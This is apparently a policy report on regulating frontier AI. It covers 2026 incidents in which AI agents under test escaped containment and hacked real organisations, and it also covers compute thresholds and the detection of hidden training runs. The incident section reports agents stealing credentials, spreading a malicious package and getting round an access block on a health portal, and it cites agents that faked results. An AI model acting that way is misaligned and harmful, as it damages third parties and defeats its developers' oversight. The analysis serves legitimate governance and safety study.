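Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that AI models attacked three real organisations during testing. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the system was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials. An internal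 research model broke into a third company and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Developers do so many runs that even much rarer failures would add up. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed what it called "billions" of training and test runs and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June.

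That agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test. When a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way in. It read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The break-in took place early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the message the next day,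 and the Prime Minister's office first heard of the incident nine days after the email.

Google may have had a similar case. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report on the Medicare break-in, mentions earlier reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. The article gives too little detail to compare this case with the others.

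| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of break-in | 11–13 July | From April | 19 June |
| Model | Mainly a research model never meant for release; also GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model | An internal research model; Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic does not say were on sale at the time | An internal agent without the safeguards of public models |
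| Harm | Credentials, private code and private data taken | Credentials and data taken; malicious code run on 15 systems | Non-public files read; no evidence of access to patient records |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Anthropic, 23–24 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| When the victim knew | Within 5 days; learned after 9 that OpenAI's agents were involved | 27 July, about three months or more after the first case; one victim still not reached by 30 July | 84 days, a day after OpenAI's email arrived |
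| When a government knew | Within 10 days at the latest, from OpenAI's public statement | 30 July at the latest, from Anthropic's public statement | 84 days for the agency, 92 for the Prime Minister's office |
| When the public knew | 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's part in it | 30 July | 97 days |

Only Hugging Face detected the break-in to its own systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed theirs, and the Australian government's systems had also failed to detect one, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

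### Whether a licence would have helped

A release licence would probably not have stopped any of these break-ins. The main model in the Hugging Face attack would never have needed one. Some of the other models were commercial products or later became them, but a release licence covers the version that customers use. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public models would have detected the attack, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did.

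A release licence could make escapes during testing more common, because examiners would want to know how well a model can hack before approving it. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their agents' hacking ability when they lost control of them. More tests would create more chances of an escape unless the law also required secure places to run them.

A licence to train would have helped only if its conditions covered testing and containment. The developers needed to stop agents from getting out of their networks, which conditions designed to prevent theft by intruders don't address. A licence could usefully have required OpenAI to suspend tests and call in the authority whenever agents took control of an internal system. That could have halted the hacking tests on 5 July, six days before the attack.

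Anthropic's licence would also have had to cover its contractor, Irregular. An inspector who relied on paperwork would have found nothing wrong, because neither company knew about the open connection. Someone would have had to check whether a machine in the test could reach the internet.

The Medicare agent needed internet access because the test was to find information online, so OpenAI needed to watch what the agent did there and intervene. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had added monitoring so that staff can stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

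The companies disagree about how far their models were at fault. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than a training failure. OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes its models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Better containment would deal with an open connection, but a model that looks for ways round its restrictions also needs different training. A licence that covered only the building and the network would miss this second problem.

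Lawmakers could impose all these conditions without a licence, as ordinary duties backed by fines. The incidents are therefore strong evidence for rules that apply before release, but weaker evidence for making developers wait for permission. A licence would also let a regulator block tests until the developer had shown that its sandbox worked. OpenAI and Anthropic both overestimated their own containment, so an outside check could be valuable, provided the examiners were better than the developers at finding the gaps.

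### What a reporting duty would have changed

The public learned of the Medicare break-in 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to record what had happened and another 29 to tell the Australian government, which announced the break-in 14 days later. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have cut the 29 days to about three if the break-in counted as a critical safety incident. It would not have shortened the 54 days, because the 72 hours would not yet have started, so a reporting law also needs to require companies to monitor for incidents.

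OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, but a company can give a provisional warning while it checks. Within three days of identifying its incidents, Anthropic notified the victims it could reach.

A reporting duty would have mattered most before the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI connected its own agents with it on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. A duty to report the loss of an internal system on 5 July might have brought in outside experts while the break-in could still be prevented. That duty would have needed to cover near misses, since nobody outside OpenAI was yet known to have been harmed.

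California's SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so none of these break-ins would have qualified on that ground. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to tell victims, and said they would welcome a legal duty.

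Reports also help other developers. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and might otherwise have found nothing. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such investigations would be much fuller than a review limited to one week chosen by the developer.

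### Whether existing law already covers this

Breaking into a computer is already illegal, and opponents of new rules on development can cite this. But American hacking law requires intent, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have meant its agents to enter these systems. A prosecutor might have a stronger case if a company ignored repeated warnings, though even that might show carelessness rather than intent.

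Australian law also prohibits computer intrusions, and the government at first said the Medicare case raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. The federal police later said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which reports this, also states that the agent broke no current law, although no court has ruled on this. The government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent such conduct, which might let prosecutors act without proving that anyone at the company wanted the break-in.

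Civil liability fits the Hugging Face attack better. The victim knows who was responsible, the developer can pay, and a court can estimate the cost of investigating the attack and replacing stolen credentials. Anthropic's cases are harder because the two victims it reached had noticed nothing and would have had no reason to sue without a voluntary disclosure. In the Medicare case, the damages would probably be too small to influence a company of OpenAI's size. Liability in these cases therefore depends on disclosure, and even then a developer pays only for the damage its agents did, not for the greater damage they risked.

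### How serious the harm was

None of the published accounts describes anything near the 50 deaths or serious injuries, or the $1 billion in property damage, that the FRONTIER Act uses to define a catastrophic risk. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact of the Medicare break-in "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Human hackers have done far more harm in Australia. A 2024 attack on MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people, according to Cyprus Mail. A critic of licensing can fairly ask why the Medicare break-in should justify a stricter rule when it did much less harm.

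One answer is that the damage was small because the agents were looking for test answers and health statistics, and mostly took what seemed useful for that. At Hugging Face they had enough access to change a private code repository, although none of their changes reached the software that customers use. An intruder with the same access who wanted to destroy data or spread malicious code could have done much worse.

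Critics can point out that the same break-ins do not show that an unreleased model is likely to cause a catastrophe, although they do show that developers can lose control of capable agents during testing. Anthropic found no evidence that any of its models was pursuing a goal of its own. Its latest model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but three incidents are too few to establish a trend. An official would have struggled to justify an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act in any of these cases.

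### Internal use after testing

Developers also use unreleased models internally. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company could use its best model to speed up its own AI research, then use the improved successor to speed it up further, while outsiders saw little of either model. A model with hidden aims might gain influence over the systems that build later models, or a small group of people might acquire great power without public scrutiny. Apollo recommended that companies decide in advance who may use such a model and for what, oversee that use, and share some information with governments.

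The incidents of 2026 support one premise of this argument, that a model can affect the outside world before anyone outside the company has access to it. The agents were taking tests or being trained, not running a company's research, so the incidents are not examples of the process Apollo feared. Using a model for internal research could still be riskier in one respect, because a useful research assistant needs access to the company's code and computers, which a sandbox is supposed to withhold.

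Most laws do little to regulate models before their release. SB 53 requires large developers to provide risk summaries but not to get approval. Neither the European Commission's power to withdraw models nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's ban on deployment covers internal use, but the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would.

Australia may go further. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in November that a new regulator would oversee security controls throughout the development and deployment of AI systems and test models independently. He plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. He also said the government's review had recommended mandatory reporting, but the review only advised the government to "consider" it, according to the official text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Companies that report promptly are likely to receive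 some protection from penalties, which would reduce their incentive to keep quiet.

The Australian parliamentary committee has proposed something closer to a training licence. To train a new model in Australia, a company would have to give security agencies early access to it. The committee would also place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents. Early access might show agencies what a model can do, but the experts would be better placed to notice a failing sandbox because they could see alerts as they came in.

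## Does training compute still show which models are dangerous?

Lawmakers who set a compute threshold assume that more training compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model can do more harm. Researchers have measured the relationship between compute and capability closely, and it has weakened since lawmakers chose the present thresholds. The relationship between capability and harm was never strong. For example, if two developers use the same amount of compute and only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, both models still fall on the same side of the threshold.

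### How closely compute tracks ability

The evidence for the first link begins with scaling laws. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use one that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. In this law, a model's error in predicting text is roughly proportional to

1 / compute^0.15.

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining error by about 29%. This applies only to the part of the error that training can remove, since no model could predict text perfectly.

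Regulators care more about whether a model can break into a computer or help someone make a weapon than about how well it predicts text. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, come somewhat closer to measuring those abilities. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses benchmark scores to estimate the compute behind models whose developers won't disclose it. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then reads the unknown model's compute off the curve. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the compute of one known model at a time and estimating it. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

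That is fairly accurate, given that the European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten. But Epoch AI had to exclude models that were less efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family, and it does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The link is therefore close only among models of roughly the same generation and type. Even among those, some errors would put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

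*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, tested the link between training compute and test scores. Meta released eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months, so its methods can hardly have improved between them. The trend across those models predicted scores for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5 that were about right or slightly too low. This calculation assumes that GPT-4.5 took ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimates put the ratio nearer three, in which case GPT-4.5 did better than its compute would suggest.

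Transformer notes that leading models tend to arrive in waves with similar abilities and similar training compute, and gives GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 as an example. Epoch AI's figures for the four all fall between 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. However, Epoch AI inferred the Claude 3.5 figure from the model's benchmark scores, and partly did the same for Gemini, so those two figures aren't independent evidence that models with similar abilities used similar compute.

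### Hooker's critique

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), which calls them shortsighted and likely to fail. Sara Hooker wrote it while she led a research lab at Cohere, a company that builds language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned her essay into advice for policymakers. Cohere has a commercial interest in where governments set the thresholds, but most of Hooker's evidence is public and easy to check.

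Her main evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, for example, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the average top score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

These comparisons use parameter counts, but the legal thresholds are based on compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and about 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama therefore used almost a fifth of Falcon's compute, though it has only 4% of the parameters. Llama is also newer, so the example mainly shows that methods improved, not that compute matters little among models released at the same time.

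Hooker's objection to how lawmakers chose their thresholds is stronger. Scaling laws predict a model's average error but are little help in predicting when a particular skill will appear. Code generation has improved fairly predictably with compute, but many other skills have improved erratically, and researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. So nobody can calculate how much compute it takes before a model can design a weapon, and lawmakers did not justify the choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ in any of the legislation Hooker examined.

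*Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, says that lawmakers still have not explained their choice of thresholds. It also describes a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI, which requires investors to report certain deals involving models above 10²³ FLOP and forbids some above 10²⁵. If state laws are included, American thresholds now span a factor of a thousand. The rules have different purposes, so the thresholds need not match, but it is hard to believe that each marks a real change in danger.

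Hooker also showed that a single compute threshold works badly for specialised models. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM used six times that much compute but seemed no more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also have avoided the rule by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. The general thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP are too high to help, because Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none.

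One of her criticisms is now out of date. In 2024 no released model was known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, so she worried that the American threshold might have no practical effect. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### The GPT-5 surprise

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, further supports Hooker's argument. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each earlier main version of GPT had been roughly 100 times larger than the last. Had that continued, pre-training GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training.

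Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, although it calls the estimate imprecise. If both conclusions are right, OpenAI's newest flagship would have been below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but probably above the European one.

OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5. Much of that compute went on experiments, which the official totals largely leave out.

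Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to scale post-training further. Outsiders cannot confirm this from public figures. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a model from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the largest run would have passed 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Either growth has slowed or developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to tell. A regulator that receives notifications could find out which, and this is a modest argument for requiring them.

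### How a developer can do more with less

Efficiency gains come partly from cleaner data and better designs. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. For a model of the same size, that means roughly a sixth of the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such progress the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute.

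Later training can hide the size of a project. Ordinary fine-tuning uses so little compute that leaving it out of the total rarely matters, but Pistillo and Villalobos worry that developers will stop below a threshold and then continue training under another name. A developer might stay under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by using 8 × 10²⁵ for pre-training and another 4 × 10²⁵ for what it calls fine-tuning, even though the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. A developer can also enlarge a finished model by adding untrained parameters and training from there, which takes 20% to 76% less compute than starting from scratch.

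Inference compute can also substitute for training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount on each request can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. For mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the answers, still more inference can make up for 1,000 times less training compute, or even greater reductions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests, however, that a model at GPT-4's level might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. Every request also needs the extra compute, so the method is impractical for a popular chatbot. It suits someone who needs only a few very good answers, as an attacker searching for one flaw in a bank's software might.

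Distillation weakens the link further. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a model on a stronger model's outputs, or otherwise reusing an existing model, can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. They describe how a company could train a large model, never sell it, and use it to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned explains that such a company could keep the large model off the European market and sell only the smaller one there. He notes that the EU could still regulate the smaller model if tests showed it was capable enough.

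Developers can also combine models. Harned describes researchers who linked six open models so that each could read the others' answers. Together the models beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, on a test of how well models follow instructions. It is unclear whose compute a regulator should count in such a case.

Distillation usually needs a stronger model to copy from, so it is more likely to spread an existing ability than to create a new one. A regulator that covers the strongest models may therefore still see a new dangerous ability there first, even if many smaller models acquire it soon afterwards.

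### How fast a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. A tenfold fall then takes

1 / log₁₀(r) years.

Researchers disagree widely about r. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which makes r roughly 3. Their range was 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold fall could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years. Epoch AI researchers who later compared models across many benchmarks estimated r at about 6. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has suggested that r might be as high as 60 for developers catching up with an ability that another model already has. This is the most tentative of the three estimates, and distillation helps most when developers are catching up.

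The last two columns below apply these rates to an ability that first appears in a model the size of Grok 4.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Time from 5 × 10²⁶ to below 10²⁶ | Time from 5 × 10²⁶ to below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 11 months | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | 0.56 years | 5 months | 1 year |

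The European threshold is lower than the American one, which gives it an extra seven months to two years, depending on the rate. A legislature that takes several years to amend a law would fall behind at any of these rates.

Open-weight models suggest that the slowest rate is too optimistic. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Models that small usually fall below both the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP thresholds. For example, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it matched the capabilities of a model like GPT-4o, trained a year earlier with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute needed for those capabilities would have fallen about tenfold in that year.

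Some of that fall may come from distillation or tuning models to do well on popular tests. Epoch AI measured the lag with tests of knowledge and science, a broad index of ability and a ranking by users, none of which is a test of hacking. An attack can take hundreds of linked steps, and a small model that answers exam questions well may still fail partway through. The lag on cyber tasks could therefore be longer than a year, and a regulator worried about hacking would need to measure it separately.

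### Harmless models caught and dangerous ones missed

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and another 22 that might have. Only Grok-3 was clearly above 10²⁶, though Grok 4 has since joined it. Epoch AI put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ but called the figure speculative and gave a range that extended down to 5 × 10²⁵. The true number of models above 10²⁵ must be higher by now, since many developers publish too little for anyone to estimate their compute.

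Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its more extreme scenarios. It projected 235 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP and 165 above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Both forecasts assume that developers keep using more compute, and the shift that produced GPT-5 could make them too high. Regulators might also have to deal with more models than Epoch AI counts, because it treats a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one.

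A fixed threshold therefore tends to cover more models that aren't dangerous, and miss more that are, as time passes. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and is still above the European threshold. Small open models now match it on many tests but fall below the threshold, so a regulator could end up supervising an obsolete model and not an equally capable one that people can run at home.

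If the developer only has to register the model, a compute threshold that catches a harmless one should cause nothing much worse than some unnecessary paperwork, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025).

A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but catches more harmless ones and gives an agency more files to read. Wherever the threshold is set, some developers may design their models to avoid it. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest that a company might stop training just below the threshold and release a model with more errors and bias than it would otherwise have had.

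### Raising or lowering the threshold over time

Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones that adjust automatically, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60% of the median. Regulators might examine the top 5–10% of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines compute with other measures. This would keep the number of models manageable. Epoch AI's projections suggest that a simpler rule, covering any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, would do so too. In its central scenario, about 11 notable models would meet that test in 2030.

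A developer could not know before training where its model would rank among models that others had yet to build. The regulator could solve this by publishing a threshold each January, based on the previous year's largest training runs. The more serious problem is that a rising threshold releases models from supervision merely because larger ones exist. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after a rival trains one with 10²⁸.

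That danger is a reason to lower the threshold over time. Heim and Koessler think well of a measure called effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in efficiency. An early draft of California's SB 1047 took a similar approach, covering any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024.

A falling threshold would catch efficient models that a fixed one misses. The regulator would have to choose how fast it falls, but if it published that rate, developers could check before training whether a model would be covered. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁶ would fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ if divided by 3 each year, and to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ if divided by 6. Either rate would bring in many more models, including ordinary ones from small firms.

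Whether to raise or lower the threshold over time depends on which danger the regulator is worried about. Raising it suits a regulator looking for abilities that no model has had before, but lowering it is better for controlling a known ability as it spreads, so no single threshold can do both well.

### Counting more than the main training run

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning toward a model's total compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They base the figure on a scaling law under which 14.4% more compute reduces a model's error by 2%, the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable. This threshold would catch disguised retraining and exclude routine adjustments. The EU already counts later training more broadly. A developer can forecast the total before training starts, but post-training plans often change, so the developer may need to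 notify the regulator midway.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose covering every model distilled from one above the threshold, or using a threshold ten times lower for models built from other models. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 took the first approach. It covered models trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP at a compute cost of more than $100 million, and models distilled from them.

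A developer usually knows before training which teacher model its new model will learn from, but if the teacher belongs to a rival, the developer may not know how much compute went into it. A strict rule could also affect many people. By the end of 2024, the Hugging Face website listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, most of them presumably harmless. A rule that covered only students approaching their teacher's ability would spare most of these, but someone would have to test the models to find out which ones it covered.

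Inference compute is the hardest to include. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy use into an equivalent amount of training compute. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP used 1,000 times the normal compute per request, they would treat it as if it had been trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP. But the amount of inference compute depends on the user, who can change it with each request, and the developer cannot know it before training. For an open-weight model, the developer may never know it.

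### Testing ability or following the money

Capability tests come closest to measuring danger, and they could correct both kinds of error. They cannot be the only trigger for early rules because there is nothing to test until training has begun. Transformer also argues that testing every new model would mean thousands of expensive evaluations, most of them on models unlikely to be dangerous. Large companies could afford this more easily than start-ups. Screening models with cheap benchmarks first might reduce the cost, but it could miss skills the benchmarks don't cover.

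Spending and revenue triggers select companies rather than models. They are easy to apply before training because the previous year's accounts already exist. A rule based on spending would also have kept OpenAI covered when it released GPT-5, because the company's spending on research compute rose even as the compute behind its flagship model fell.

These triggers miss dangerous models made by firms with little money. A small team that distils a powerful model, for example, may spend almost nothing. A fixed trigger based on the cost of one training run, like the $100 million in the signed RAISE Act, also lets through steadily larger models, because each dollar buys more compute as chips get cheaper. Lawmakers would have to lower it regularly, just as they have to keep revising compute thresholds.

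### Whether compute still works as a first filter

Training compute is no longer a good measure of how dangerous a model is, if it ever was. But a first filter only has to include most of the models that deserve a closer look, and it can include many harmless ones too. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP still seems to meet this standard at the frontier. Epoch AI's list of models above that threshold includes some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP did worse in 2025, when it would probably have missed GPT-5.

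A filter should therefore be set well below the largest training runs, and the duty it triggers should be light enough to place little burden on harmless models. Regulators also need a way to cover dangerous models that fall below it, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model on other evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* supports keeping thresholds for now on the practical ground that cost and compute may be the only workable substitutes for evaluations until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

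None of this supports using compute alone to refuse permission for a training run. An official who did that in 2025 might have blocked a large model with ordinary abilities and allowed GPT-5 because it fell below the threshold. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must assess whether SB 53's definition of a frontier model, with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, still reflects the technology.

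## Could a large training run be kept secret?

A rule on training works only if the government can find out about the runs it covers. To hide a run, a developer has to hide the chips it uses, and the number of chips depends mostly on the compute threshold.

Take a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to that of Nvidia's H100, and suppose it reaches 40% of that speed in practice. In 90 days it performs

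0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 32,000 chips. Each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so together they draw about 45 MW, roughly as much as 40,000 American homes.

The H100 dates from 2022. A processor in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems is about two and a half times as fast and draws perhaps 2 kW, so the same run takes fewer chips and less power.

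| Training compute | H100s for 90 days | Power | GB200 processors for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (about the size of Grok 4) | 161,000 | 225 MW | 64,000 | 129 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | 12,900 | 26 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1,290 | 2.6 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | 129 | 0.26 MW |

A slower run also needs fewer chips. Over a year, 8,000 H100s drawing 11 MW could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, although competitors might well have overtaken the model by then.

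A lower threshold covers smaller training runs, which are easier to hide. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs an industrial site, while one of 10²⁴ FLOP would fit in an ordinary building. A legislature that lowers its threshold to keep up with better algorithms therefore makes the rule harder to enforce.

A large developer may be able to keep a training run secret in a publicly known data centre, because people can know that the site exists without knowing what is running there. In *New map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom*, Jacobs quotes Elon Musk as saying that 110,000 GB200 processors were running at Colossus 2, an xAI data centre near Memphis. Those processors could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under 11 days.

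### Finding the data centre

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that is visible from above. Epoch AI maps the biggest sites using satellite images, building permits and company documents. Its researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much power a site uses. Jacobs notes that this estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn.

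*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI treaties, reports that the sites Epoch AI has mapped hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, a Polish report on the map, gives the same share. Jacobs describes the 15% as the share in sites that nobody has found, which seems to be a misreading. Epoch AI looked only for very large sites, so we can't infer from the low figure how much a thorough search would find.

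Koopmanschap and Barten also use results from Joshua Clymer, who built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample. It missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW, because smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

| H100s or equivalent | Compute in 90 days | Cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
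| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings |

In 90 days, a site at the 10 MW limit could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with H100s or 4 × 10²⁵ with GB200 processors. Both figures fall between the main legal thresholds, 10²⁵ in Europe and 10²⁶ in America. Satellites therefore have a good chance of finding a site that trains a model at the American threshold within three months, but could miss one that trains at the European threshold.

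Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one near the top of that range would be hard to hide.

Electricity records offer a second way to find a site. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's demand stays high. A 10 MW customer is easy for a power company to notice, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Inspectors could visit that many sites, but not the millions of customers that draw 100 kW, which is enough for about 100 H100s. A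 site with its own generators might not show up in a power company's records, but the generators leave other evidence. Epoch AI's researchers, for example, used satellite images to confirm that xAI had connected gas turbines at Colossus 2.

Satellite images and power records can identify a suspicious building, but someone then has to go inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining infrared images, inspections and the records of companies that supply data centre equipment. It also suggests that inspectors check the design of data centres, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants, to look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

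### Developers' reports and whistleblowers

The cheapest way for a government to learn about a training run is to require the developer to report it, as the United States did until January 2025 and the EU still does. Reports can cover plans and safety tests, which satellites cannot detect, but a reporting requirement does not catch developers who lie.

President Biden's executive order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, roughly three times as many as a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. A developer concealing such a run could therefore have used a cluster too small to require reporting.

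Employees may report a secret training run. Suppose 200 people know about the run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 87%. With only 20 people, it falls to 18%. In reality the chances are not independent, because loyalty or fear of the authorities can silence everyone at once.

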